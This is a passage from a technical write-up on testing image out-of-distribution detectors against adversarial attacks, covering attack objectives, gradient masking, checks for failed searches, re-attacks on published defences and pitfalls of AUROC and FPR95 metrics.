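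Chen and colleagues instead minimised the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, so an attack that fully minimises entropy also maximises confidence. Short of that point, lower entropy can come with lower confidence. With ten classes, giving two classes 50% each produces lower entropy but also lower confidence than giving one class 60% and eight others 5% each. The difference matters most for a defended detector, whose confidence may never get close to 100%.

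An energy detector needs a different search, because energy depends on the level of the logits as well as their differences. Suppose three logits start at 2, 1 and 0, and an attack on confidence pushes them to 2, −6 and −7. The confidence rises from 67% to 99.95%, but the energy score (with $T = 1$) falls from 2.41 to 2.00, so an energy detector would rate the altered image as more likely to be an outlier than the original. An attack on the energy score instead raises the logits, with most weight on the largest.

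The Mahalanobis score rises as the image's features approach the mean of a training class. For class $c$, the gradient is

$$-2 J^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

where $J$ records how each feature responds to each pixel. The search can aim at each class in turn and keep the highest score. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* used this objective against its own detector, once with features from the layer before the logits and once with features from several layers. Its formula placed no ball around a starting image, but the same objective works inside one. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* followed the signed gradient of a Mahalanobis-type score, and a very small change moved a photograph of a crab from the middle of the inlier scores to the far end of the outlier scores.

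A Mahalanobis detector may include further stages, and the search should include them. When Chen and colleagues attacked the detector in *A Simple Unified Framework*, they combined scores from several layers, as the detector does, but left out its initial shift of the input. They therefore optimized a function slightly different from the detector's score, and a search through the full detector might have found worse images.

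Nearest-neighbour scores are not smooth, because the gradient changes abruptly when a different training example becomes the $k$-th closest. For example, suppose there is a single feature, the training examples are at 0 and 1, and the score is the negative distance to the second-closest example. For an image at 0.4, the second-closest example is at 1, so the search moves right. A step of 0.2 takes it to 0.6, where the second-closest example is at 0, and the next step takes it back to 0.4. The score is −0.6 at both points, and the search could alternate between them forever. Halving the step lets it reach 0.5, where the score is −0.5, the highest possible. Auto-PGD's shrinking steps are therefore useful. Another option is to search with a smoother score, such as one based on the average distance to the $k$ closest examples, and then score every candidate with the real detector.

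### Scores that use random noise

ROSS, the detector from Stoica and colleagues that scores noisy copies of an input, measures how much the scores vary by their median absolute deviation $\sigma$, which is how far a typical score lies from the median $m$. Below a cut-off $c$, the detector returns $m$. Above it, the score is

$$c + (m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. An attacker can gain by raising the median past the cut-off and then by making the copies agree, since a smaller $\sigma$ raises the score. Climbing only the underlying score ignores the second route.

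An attacker can usually differentiate the whole calculation of the two statistics, because every noisy copy passes through the same network and the median of 25 scores has the gradient of whichever copy is in the middle. So the statistics don't inherently resist gradient attacks just because computing them involves no gradient, as Stoica and colleagues argue they do. Averaging the gradient over the copies is simpler, but with 25 copies it increases the number of gradient evaluations from 2.5 million to 62.5 million.

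*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) used a two-part objective to attack a method that checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same under small transformations of the input. The first part pushed the classifier away from the correct label. The second, averaged over transformed copies of the input, kept the new answer and its confidence stable. An attack on outliers can drop the first part because outliers have no correct label.

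Noise can also make the search pick an image that the detector accepted by chance. Suppose an unaltered outlier has a 1% chance of being accepted each time the detector scores it with fresh noise. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is 99.3%, even if the attack's changes to the image have no effect. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns of the same effect in a randomised classifier, which will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if it is run on that image often enough. A fair test chooses the image during the search, then scores it again with new noise and reports only the new score.

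### Attacking the classifier is a different test

Standard attack software usually tries to make a classifier predict something other than the correct label. An outlier has no correct label, so a tester might supply the classifier's own prediction instead. The attack then starts by lowering confidence in that class, although the detector test requires raising confidence in any class.

Published evaluations often attack the classifier using inliers and then check how a detector responds. They don't even agree on which response is correct:

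| Test | Starting image | What the attack raises | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case outlier | Outlier | Detector score | Reject |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Inlier | Classifier's error | Reject |
| Chen and colleagues' separate check | Inlier | Classifier's error | Accept |

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, then measured how well each detector separated the altered images from unaltered inliers. Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. DeepFool searched for the smallest change that would alter the predicted label. A fourth attack, masked PGD, changed a small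 patch of the image with no limit on the size of the change.

The next table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors. A high value means the detector scored altered inliers lower than unaltered ones.

| Detector score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet-1K, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.62% | 86.85% | 4.08% |
| Energy | 39.61% | 84.71% | 0.12% |
| Nearest neighbour | 69.18% | 85.84% | 55.74% |
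| Mahalanobis | 84.48% | 79.60% | 99.95% |

The ImageNet-1K figures are for the ResNet-50 classifier. The AUROCs for Swin-T, another ImageNet-1K classifier, are identical to those for the smaller ImageNet-200 dataset. This suggests a copying error, so neither set of AUROCs is safe to use for comparison.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind are not ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to such attacks. The results show that most of the 16 are poor at detecting attacks on a classifier, but not how high an attacker could push the detector score, because none of the attacks was designed to raise it. The gap between PGD and DeepFool probably reflects where each attack stops. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error after the label has changed, which tends to produce a confident wrong answer. DeepFool stops near the boundary between two classes, where confidence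 is low and a confidence-based detector is likely to flag the input.

In the separate check whose CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier, Chen and colleagues used ten steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255 and counted a rejection as a mistake. On CIFAR-100, the rejection rates ranged from 0.06% to 8.08%. Softmax confidence had the lowest rate, although it is designed to reject about 5% of unaltered inliers, so the attack had made these images look more typical than unaltered ones. Lorenz and colleagues found a similar result for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, where the detector accepted 99.34% of the altered images. They count this as a failure, but it would be a success by Chen and colleagues' standard.

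The same network can give very different results when the attack targets the detector. The Outlier Exposure detector, set to accept 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accepted 88% of those altered to fool the classifier. When Chen and colleagues attacked the detector instead, altering both inliers and outliers with the same radius and number of steps, its FPR95 rose from 4.47% to 99.99%. The 88% is for altered inliers and the FPR95 is for altered outliers, so the first can't be used in place of the second.

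Neither kind of test can replace the other. A detector that treats altered inliers exactly like unaltered ones, and rejects every image in the ball around every outlier, would have an AUROC of 50% in Lorenz and colleagues' test and an adversarial AUROC of 100%. A detector that easily detects the side effects of an attack on the classifier, but has no protection against an attacker who removes them, can score well in Lorenz and colleagues' test and have a low adversarial AUROC.

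*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives an example of the second case. A Mahalanobis detector caught every altered CIFAR-10 image when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker added to its objective a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still achieved its original goal at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to separate data that the attacker hadn't used, did no better. These results show how much a perfect detection rate can depend on the attacker ignoring the detector. They provide little evidence of how this detector would do inside a small ball, because the changes had an l2 length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) of about 12, whereas a change within an l-infinity radius of 8/255 can have an l2 length of at most 1.7 on these images.

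## Checking that the search has not failed

An altered outlier that the detector accepts proves that the detector has a weakness. Anyone can confirm the result by measuring the change to each pixel and running the detector once. If the search finds no such image, the ball may not contain one, or the search may have missed it.

A search can fall short of the worst-case score but never exceed it. For a given set of inliers and outliers, the adversarial AUROC is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC. It may overstate the detector's robustness, and further searching can only lower it. Bitterwolf and colleagues designed attacks specifically for outliers and still warned that some of their adversarial AUROCs might be too high.

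If the search fails on every outlier, it returns the original scores, and the adversarial AUROC equals the ordinary one. So an AUROC that barely falls under attack may mean either that the detector is robust or that the search failed.

### Flat regions around outliers

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use to an attack even though a damaging input exists. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes three forms, following earlier work by Athalye and colleagues. Gradients may be missing or wrong because a step in the network has no derivative or because of numerical errors. They may depend on random noise, as they do for ROSS. Or they may be too small or too large to use.

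The gradient of the score is often exactly zero near outliers. The networks in these tests are built from ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If every sum in one layer is negative for some image, that layer outputs only zeros for it and for every sufficiently similar image. The later layers then produce the same logits for all of these images, so the score is constant in that region and a search that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

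Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unlikely that an accurate classifier is flat throughout the ball around an inlier. To predict well there, it has to respond to what the image shows. Around an outlier it does not have to, and many defences encourage flatness by training the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for every outlier. A layer that switches off completely can produce this even spread for all of them. In the defended digit networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained, the gradient was exactly zero at most outliers.

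When the score is flat around the starting image, the gradient there is zero whether or not the detector is robust. If the flat region fills the whole ball, no permitted change affects the score, so the detector is robust there. If it covers only part of the ball, there may be a much higher score just outside the flat region but still within the ball.

A network with two pixels shows how this can mislead a tester. Let its detector score be

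$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where $\text{relu}(a) = \max(0, a)$. The outlier is the grey image $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the radius is 0.1, so the ball is a square whose sides run from 0.4 to 0.6. At the centre both sums are exactly 0. Standard software takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, so the gradient is zero, the search never moves, and it reports a worst-case score of 0.

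The true worst case is 0.2. Because $g$ is convex, it reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. The two corners with $x_1 = 0.6$ score 0.2, and the two with $x_1 = 0.4$ score 0.

A random start usually finds the maximum. The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles of equal area, and the outcome depends on which one the search starts in:

| Starting triangle | Active units | Gradient | End of the search | Score found |
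|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both | (2, 0) | Right edge | 0.2 |
| Top | Second only | (1, 1) | Top right corner | 0.2 |
| Bottom | First only | (1, −1) | Bottom right corner | 0.2 |
| Left | Neither | (0, 0) | Does not move | 0 |

A single random start gets stuck with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all get stuck with probability $(1/4)^5 = 1/1024$. Restarts work this well only because most of the square has a nonzero gradient. If 99% of a ball were flat, five random starts would all get stuck about 95% of the time.

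*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating gradient masking as a matter of degree, and criticises existing tests for mostly giving yes-or-no answers. For the worst-case search, a tester can start by measuring the share of random starting images whose gradient is exactly zero, which is 25% in the two-pixel network. This requires no extra gradient computations, since the search already computes these gradients.

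Rounding can also flatten a score. Suppose a network outputs $h$, the detector computes the probability that the input is an outlier as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$, and the score is $-p$. At $h = 20$ the probability is about 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. Software that computes the slope as $p(1 - p)$ then gets 0, even though $h$ still changes with the image. A tester can avoid the problem by searching for the image with the lowest $h$, which is also the worst-case image for the score.

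A search can fail even without any of these defects. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies a subtler problem that also makes classifiers look more robust than they are. So usable gradients at every start are reassuring, but they don't show that the search found the worst case.

### Better starts and smaller steps

Auto-PGD normally starts from an image drawn at random from the whole ball. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such a large random change often moved an outlier into a flat region, so they instead started within 0.01 of the original in every pixel. On CIFAR-10, where the radius was 0.01, this was the same as the normal start.

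Starting close to the original helps only if the network isn't flat there. It makes no difference in the two-pixel network, where the flat triangle has its tip at the centre and takes up a quarter of any smaller square around it. It also wasn't enough for the defended digit networks, which were flat at most of the original outliers. For these, Bitterwolf and colleagues added an attack that starts by raising the contrast. It sets every pixel value above $1 - \varepsilon$ to 1 and lowers every other value by $\varepsilon$, stopping at 0. With a radius of 0.3, a value of 0.8 becomes 1, 0.6 becomes 0.3, and 0.2 becomes 0. They found that the higher-contrast images were more likely to have usable gradients. This is probably because strong contrast makes an image more like the white-on-black digits that the network responds to.

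No single start works for every network. In the two-pixel example, raising the contrast leads to $(0.4, 0.4)$, where the gradient is again zero.

Even from a good start, a search can step into a flat region and get stuck. Suppose one pixel value $x$ starts at 0.02, can range from 0 to 0.12, and gives a score of $\text{relu}(0.05 - |x - 0.06|)$. The score is 0.01 at the start, rises to 0.05 at $x = 0.06$, and is 0 from $x = 0.11$ upwards. The gradient at the start correctly points to higher values of $x$, but a step of 0.1 overshoots the peak and lands at 0.12, where the gradient is zero, so the search stays there.

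The contrast-raising attack guards against this by backtracking. It takes 200 steps, starting with a step size of 0.1. When a step doesn't raise the confidence, the search returns to the previous image and halves the step size. After a successful step, it multiplies the step size by 1.1. In the example, the search would return to 0.02, try a step of 0.05, and reach 0.07, where the score is 0.04. Without this addition, Auto-PGD can return to its best image only at checkpoints, which may be many steps away.

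Bitterwolf and colleagues also started this backtracking search from the images they transferred from other networks. An image that makes one digit classifier confident probably has some features of a digit, so it's more likely to activate units in another.

Without these transferred starts, the CEDA network would have looked much more robust, and a comparison with Outlier Exposure would have favoured it largely because its gradients were less useful for the search. The two defences differ only in the formula that penalises confidence, so Bitterwolf and colleagues were surprised that they behaved very differently in this respect. With the transferred starts, the two MNIST networks had similar adversarial AUROCs: 82.1% for CEDA and 76.8% for Outlier Exposure against pictures of clothing, and 52.8% and 50.9% against letters.

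Someone testing only one detector has no other networks to take starting points from, but can train an ordinary classifier on the same inliers. An undefended classifier is easy to attack, and the attack on the detector can then start from the images that fool it.

After running several attacks, the tester should keep the highest score for each outlier before computing the AUROC. Suppose every inlier scores 0.5 and two outliers each score 0.1. One attack raises the first outlier to 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.1, and another attack does the reverse. Each attack alone gives an AUROC of 50%. Taking the higher score for each outlier gives 0%, which is correct because the ball around each outlier contains an image that scores above every inlier.

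### Two published defences under a stronger search

Meinke and colleagues used a wider set of attacks to re-examine two defences, ATOM and ACET. Both train a network on outliers that an attack has altered.

ATOM, a method from Chen and colleagues' paper of the same name, adds an outlier class to the classifier and uses the probability of that class to detect outliers. Before each pass through the training data, it scores a large random sample of auxiliary outliers and selects some that are hard for the current network to reject. It then trains on these outliers, using PGD to alter half of each batch. Hein and colleagues used the training method ACET with noise images, but Chen and colleagues trained their version on randomly chosen auxiliary outliers.

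Meinke and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on each outlier:

- Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five random restarts.
- The 200-step backtracking search from seven starts. Three were random images from the ball, three were copies of the original with very faint noise, and one was a version with lower contrast, in which every pixel value had moved towards mid-grey as far as the radius allowed.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

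Every attack tried to increase the final score that the detector uses. Together, the attacks used up to 3,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per outlier.

The new attack targeted networks that Chen and colleagues had trained and published. According to Meinke and colleagues, both the training and the original robustness claims used a radius of 8/255. The new attack used a radius of 0.01, less than a third as large, so it should have been easier to resist.

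The next table gives adversarial AUROCs. The published figures are averages over six outlier sets, while each re-attack figure is for a single set. The related CIFAR set is CIFAR-100 when the inliers are CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 when the inliers are CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Inliers | Published average | Re-attack: related CIFAR set | Re-attack: house numbers | Re-attack: classrooms | Re-attack: smooth noise |
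|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

Three of the four networks had almost no robustness left. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 held up, so the finding that better attacks break both defences is only partly true of ACET. Meinke and colleagues also exaggerate the original claims by describing them as near-perfect. The published averages for ATOM were high but not near-perfect, and those for ACET were well below that.

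The published averages and the re-attack share only one outlier set, the house numbers, but it is enough to show that the ATOM averages were too high. On that set, the re-attack gave an AUROC of 8.6% for ATOM on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, and the true value at the larger radius of 8/255 can't be higher. Even with 100% on the other five sets, ATOM's average could be at most $(500 + 8.6)/6$, or about 84.8%, but the published figure was 88.9%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives a limit of 83.4%, compared with a published 88.0%. If the published averages are for these networks and that radius, the original attack must have missed many damaging images.

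Meinke and colleagues report only the combined outcome of the new attacks, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. The original attack may have climbed into flat regions, started in them, or been too short.

Yoon and colleagues had tested ATOM on the same task, separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and came to the opposite conclusion:

| | Yoon and colleagues | Meinke and colleagues |
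|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary AUROC | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Access | Scores only | Full access, plus one attack with scores only |
| Search for each outlier | One search of 20,000 steps | Auto-PGD, backtracking search and Square Attack |
| Adversarial AUROC | 99.2% | 8.6% |

The radius can't explain a gap of more than 90 points, since it was the same in both tests. The two groups probably used the same ATOM network, because their ordinary AUROCs are identical. The most likely explanation is the attack Yoon and colleagues used, random coordinate descent. It picks a pixel value at random, estimates from the detector's scores how changing it would affect the result, and changes it accordingly. With 3,072 pixel values, 20,000 steps change each one only six or seven times on average. Each change also has only a small effect, so the search has to detect tiny differences in score.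 Yoon and colleagues cautioned that their attack should be weaker than one with full access to the detector.

Their result for CEDA is further evidence that their attack was too weak. They took the CEDA network from the public repository of Bitterwolf and colleagues and attacked it at the same radius of 0.01. They found an adversarial AUROC of 69.0% against house numbers, while Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported 25.7%. ATOM's true adversarial AUROC is therefore much closer to 8.6% than to 99.2%, and it may be lower still.

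The attack by Meinke and colleagues can fall short too. They ran it on a network that Bitterwolf and colleagues had trained with the version of their defence that applies the worst-case requirement to the easier 80% of auxiliary images. With CIFAR-100 as outliers and a radius of 0.01, they measured an adversarial AUROC of 63.9%, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found 48.2%. Each group attacked 1,000 outliers, so sampling error of a point or two can't account for a difference of nearly 16 points. The later paper's list of attacks doesn't include transferred starts, which may be why the later attack missed images that the earlier one found. Meinke and colleagues point out that this network is hard to attack because the search has to raise its confidence in what is essentially a random class. Their attack was nearly optimal against their own detector, where a proof shows that no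 attack could lower the adversarial AUROCs by more than 1.4 points on any of the outlier sets in their main comparison.

High scores on uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random, are especially suspect. Meinke and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with no defence, had an adversarial AUROC of 83.1% against uniform noise, but no more than 10.4% against any of the other eleven outlier sets they tried. Noise may really be harder to turn into something the network accepts, but the search may also do worse there. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack could lower many of the high results on noise. Including noise in an average may therefore add a figure that mostly reflects how badly the search did.

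### A short list of checks

A few extra runs can expose many failed searches, although passing all of them doesn't prove that a search found the worst case.

- Use more steps. The adversarial AUROC should fall and then level off, and if it's still falling at the last step, the search was too short. The attack on *HALO*, a recent detector built to resist such attacks, levelled off at around 40 steps. A search that is stuck also levels off, however. From the centre of the two-pixel square, it reports 0 after one step and after a million.

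- Increase the radius. The AUROC should not rise. At a radius of 1 the ball contains every valid image, including all the inliers, so a working search should bring the AUROC close to 0. If it stays well above that, the search is failing, and the results at smaller radii are doubtful as well.

- Run an attack that uses only scores, such as Square Attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* lists it as a sign of healthy gradients that attacks using them do better than attacks without them. If the score-only attack does better, the gradients are misleading the search. If it does worse, it may just be a weak attack, as it probably was for ATOM.

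- Compare with random search. Score a large number of random images from each ball, and check whether any of them beats the image that the gradient search found. In the two-pixel network, three quarters of random images score above the reported worst case of 0. With thousands of pixels, random changes have much less effect than chosen ones, so passing this check says little, but failing it is conclusive.

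- Transfer images from other networks, including an undefended classifier. The developers of *HALO* exchanged altered images with ATD, another detector built to resist attacks, and found that these were somewhat less effective than direct attacks. If a transferred image scores higher than the best one from a direct search, that search has missed the worst case. The tester should then count the higher score and start a new search from that image.

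## Turning worst-case scores into a robustness number

When the searches are finished, the tester has one number for each outlier: the highest score that any attack found in its ball. Call these $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_m$, and call the scores of the unaltered inliers $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The adversarial AUROC compares every inlier with every attacked outlier:

$$\text{adversarial AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > \hat{s}_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[s_i = \hat{s}_j] \Big)$$

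Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half. The same formula gives the guaranteed AUROC when proven upper bounds replace the scores found.

Suppose four inliers score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The table shows the scores of four outliers before and after an attack, and how many inliers score above each one.

| Outlier | Score before | Inliers above it | Score after | Inliers above it |
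|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 0.40 | 4 | 0.92 | 2 |
| C | 0.60 | 4 | 0.97 | 1 |
| D | 0.85 | 3 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 7 |

There are 16 pairs, so the AUROC falls from 15/16, or about 94%, to 7/16, or about 44%.

The same scores give the adversarial FPR95, which is the share of attacked outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of inliers. With four inliers, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just below 0.80. One of the four outliers passes before the attack and three pass after it, so the rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4. If the search misses the worst case, this rate can be too low and the adversarial AUROC too high.

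Papers use several names for these quantities. Meinke and colleagues write WCAUC for the true worst-case value and AAUC for the estimate from an attack. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), work on adversarial attacks commonly reports the false positive rate as the "attack success rate". The value of such a rate depends on which outliers are in the denominator. In the example, 3/4 of all outliers pass after the attack. But D passed already, so only three outliers needed attacking, and the attack succeeded on 2/3 of those.

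### Values below 50%

An attack can push a detector's AUROC well below 50%, the average for random scores, because it raises the outliers' scores as far as it can while the inliers' scores stay the same. Real photographs of dogs might get a confidence of 0.98, and attacked outliers 0.9999. At an adversarial AUROC near 0, almost every attacked outlier scores above almost every inlier. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, an attack at a radius of 1/255 lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 94.28% to 27.48%, so the attacked outlier scored higher than the inlier in roughly 73% of pairs.

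Reversing the score does not fix a very low AUROC, even though it would turn 4% into 96%. The reversed detector would reject ordinary inliers and accept ordinary outliers, and an attacker who knew about the reversal would push scores the other way.

Rejecting suspiciously high scores doesn't help much either. Suppose an outlier scores 0.30 and its ball contains an image that scores 0.9999. The straight line between the two images lies inside the ball. If the score is continuous, as softmax confidence is, it takes every value from 0.30 to 0.9999 along that line. The attacker can therefore choose an image that scores 0.98, in the middle of the inliers' scores.

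A detector that gives every input the same score is useless, but under the usual tie rule its adversarial AUROC is 50%, which is higher than that of softmax confidence in the example above. The adversarial AUROC should therefore be reported alongside the ordinary AUROC.

### What the number averages over

The adversarial AUROC takes the worst input in each ball, then averages over the balls. In the worked example, the shares of inliers scoring above the four attacked outliers are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which average 7/16. Using only the worst outlier in the whole dataset, D, would give an AUROC of 0. Meinke and colleagues rejected that alternative as uninteresting because a single high-scoring outlier would bring the result close to zero, however well the detector handled the rest.

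Averaging can give very different detectors the same value. Suppose one detector scores half of its attacked outliers below every inlier and the other half above every inlier, while another scores every attacked outlier at the median of the inlier scores. Both have an adversarial AUROC of 50%, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the first accepts half of the attacked outliers and the second accepts all of them. A histogram of the worst-case scores next to the inlier scores would show the difference.

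Neither metric predicts how often a deployed detector will fail, since both assume that somebody attacks every outlier. If an attacker alters a randomly chosen share $a$ of the outliers, the expected share accepted is

$$(1 - a) \times \text{FPR95} + a \times \text{adversarial FPR95}$$

In the worked example, with 1% of outliers attacked, that is 25.5%, barely above the ordinary 25%. But a real attacker may not choose at random. Someone who wants any one image accepted can try several starting images and submit whichever works. If attacks succeed on only 5% of outliers, an attacker who tries 50 randomly chosen outliers will succeed with at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

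The number also doesn't reflect how common outliers are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of inliers and 75% of attacked outliers. Attacked outliers make up 44% of the inputs it accepts if they are half of all inputs, but only 0.8% if they are 1% of all inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that AUROC is not always ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) adjusts for the proportions. In this test, though, the proportions depend on the sizes of the test sets. Attacking 1,000 outliers instead of 10,000 changes the AUPR even if the detector behaves identically, while the expected AUROC stays the same. AUPR is useful here only if the tester reweights the groups to match a realistic mix.

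### Which inliers set the threshold

If the attack alters only outliers, the tester sets the threshold using unaltered inliers. If it alters inliers, with or without outliers, the tester can either keep the threshold set on unaltered inliers or adjust it so that 95% of the attacked inliers pass. A definition such as that of Chen and colleagues, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, allows either choice.

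Suppose an attack lowers the four inlier scores in the example to 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50 and leaves the outliers at 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. At the original threshold, just below 0.80, the detector still accepts one of the four outliers but now rejects two inliers. If the tester moves the threshold to just below 0.50, all four inliers pass again, but so do two outliers. Whether the attack shows up as rejected inliers or as additional accepted outliers therefore depends on whether the tester moves the threshold.

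Stoica and colleagues evidently recomputed the threshold after attacking the inliers. When they attacked only CIFAR-10 inliers, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 74.24% at a radius of 2/255 and 99.53% at 8/255. The outliers were the same unaltered images in both cases, so a threshold fixed on unaltered inliers would have given the same rate at both radii.

Moving the threshold is a reasonable way to measure how well any threshold could separate the attacked groups. But an operator sets the threshold before an attack and may never learn of it. For a deployed system, a tester should keep the original threshold and report the share of attacked inliers the detector rejects and the share of attacked outliers it accepts.

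### Ties

Bitterwolf and colleagues worried about the half point for ties. Under the usual rule, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over the classes for every input gets an AUROC of 50%, even though it doesn't separate inliers from outliers. A classifier that gave exactly 100% confidence to every outlier and to 80% of inliers, and lower confidence to the remaining inliers, would get an AUROC of 40%, all of it from ties.

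They therefore defined a conservative AUROC, which drops the half point:

$$\text{conservative AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[s_i > \hat{s}_j]$$

Both classifiers now get 0%. The formula that Meinke and colleagues print also uses a strict inequality, so ties add nothing to the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues got the same result from both rules for every value in their paper, but they had seen models for which limited numerical precision made confidences indistinguishable.

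The rounding to 1 described earlier can cause such ties. In single precision, an inlier whose largest logit exceeds the other nine by 20 ties with an attacked outlier whose lead is 30, but double precision separates them. It's worth computing the AUROC under both rules and, if the results differ, recomputing the scores with more precision before choosing a rule.

Ties can distort FPR95 even more. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts an input that scores exactly at the threshold as accepted. Other software may accept only inputs above it, which is also the rule used here. For the detector that gives every input the same score, a threshold set at the 5th percentile of the inlier scores equals that score. The FPR95 is then 100% if inputs at the threshold pass and 0% if they don't. The 0% looks perfect, but only because the detector rejects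 every input, including the inliers. Reporting the share of inliers that passed would expose the mistake.

### Averages over outlier datasets

A paper that tests several outlier sets often reports one average, which can change considerably with the weights. The adversarial AUROCs of Bitterwolf and colleagues' Outlier Exposure network for CIFAR-10 ranged from 3.7% on house numbers to 75.7% on uniform noise. Weighting the four sets equally gives an average of 27.6%, while weighting them by the number of images in the full test sets gives 20.9%, because more than half of those images are house numbers. Leaving out the noise and weighting the other three sets equally gives 11.6%.

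Even closely related outlier sets can give opposite results. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM for CIFAR-10 and attacked it on two versions of LSUN, a collection of scene images. Its adversarial AUROC was 12.1% on cropped images and 98.4% on resized ones. The average, about 55%, is far from both. Results for each set, or at least the lowest of them, are more useful than the average because an attacker who can choose the kind of image will choose one that works.

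### Subsets and sampling error

Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked only part of most outlier sets but computed ordinary AUROCs on the full sets. The difference between their ordinary and adversarial AUROCs therefore reflects the choice of images as well as the attack. This hardly matters when the AUROC falls by 90 points, but it can matter for a robust detector that loses only one or two. Meinke and colleagues avoided the problem by computing both AUROCs on the same fixed subset.

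The subset should be a random sample. The first 1,000 images of a dataset sorted by class may cover only a few classes.

The limit of 1.6 percentage points given earlier for the standard error with 1,000 outliers applies when the AUROC is near 50%. For an AUROC of $p$, the standard error from sampling $m$ outliers is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

At 4%, this is 0.6 points. With the 300 classroom images and an AUROC near 50%, it is 2.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval could extend almost 6 points either way. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* compared the robustness of two Mahalanobis-type scores using 128 outliers, for which the limit is 4.4 points. Sampling 10,000 inliers adds an error of at most 0.5 points, which has little effect on the total.

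These limits are often too cautious for comparing two detectors attacked on the same outliers. The tester can instead subtract one detector's share from the other's for each outlier and calculate the standard error of the differences. The subtraction cancels the variation that comes from some outliers being hard for both detectors. Suppose two detectors have adversarial AUROCs of 62% and 60% on the same 1,000 outliers, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then 0.6 points, so the gap of 2 points is unlikely to be chance. Treating the results as independent would give a standard error of up to 2.2 points, at which the same gap could easily be chance.

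For FPR95, each outlier either passes or doesn't, so the same formula applies, with the rate in place of $p$. The formula is unreliable when no outlier passes, because it gives an error of zero even though, with 1,000 outliers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

Published error bars may not reflect variation from the choice of outliers. Meinke and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments five times and found small fluctuations, but they kept the outlier subsets fixed, so their error bars show how much the result changes when the network is retrained. Neither kind of error bar accounts for a search that fails to find the worst-case outlier in a perturbation ball.

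### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

The two metrics can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. Here are two detectors, each with four inliers and four attacked outliers:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier scores | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 |
| Attacked outlier scores | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Adversarial AUROC | 12/16 = 75% | 8/16 = 50% |
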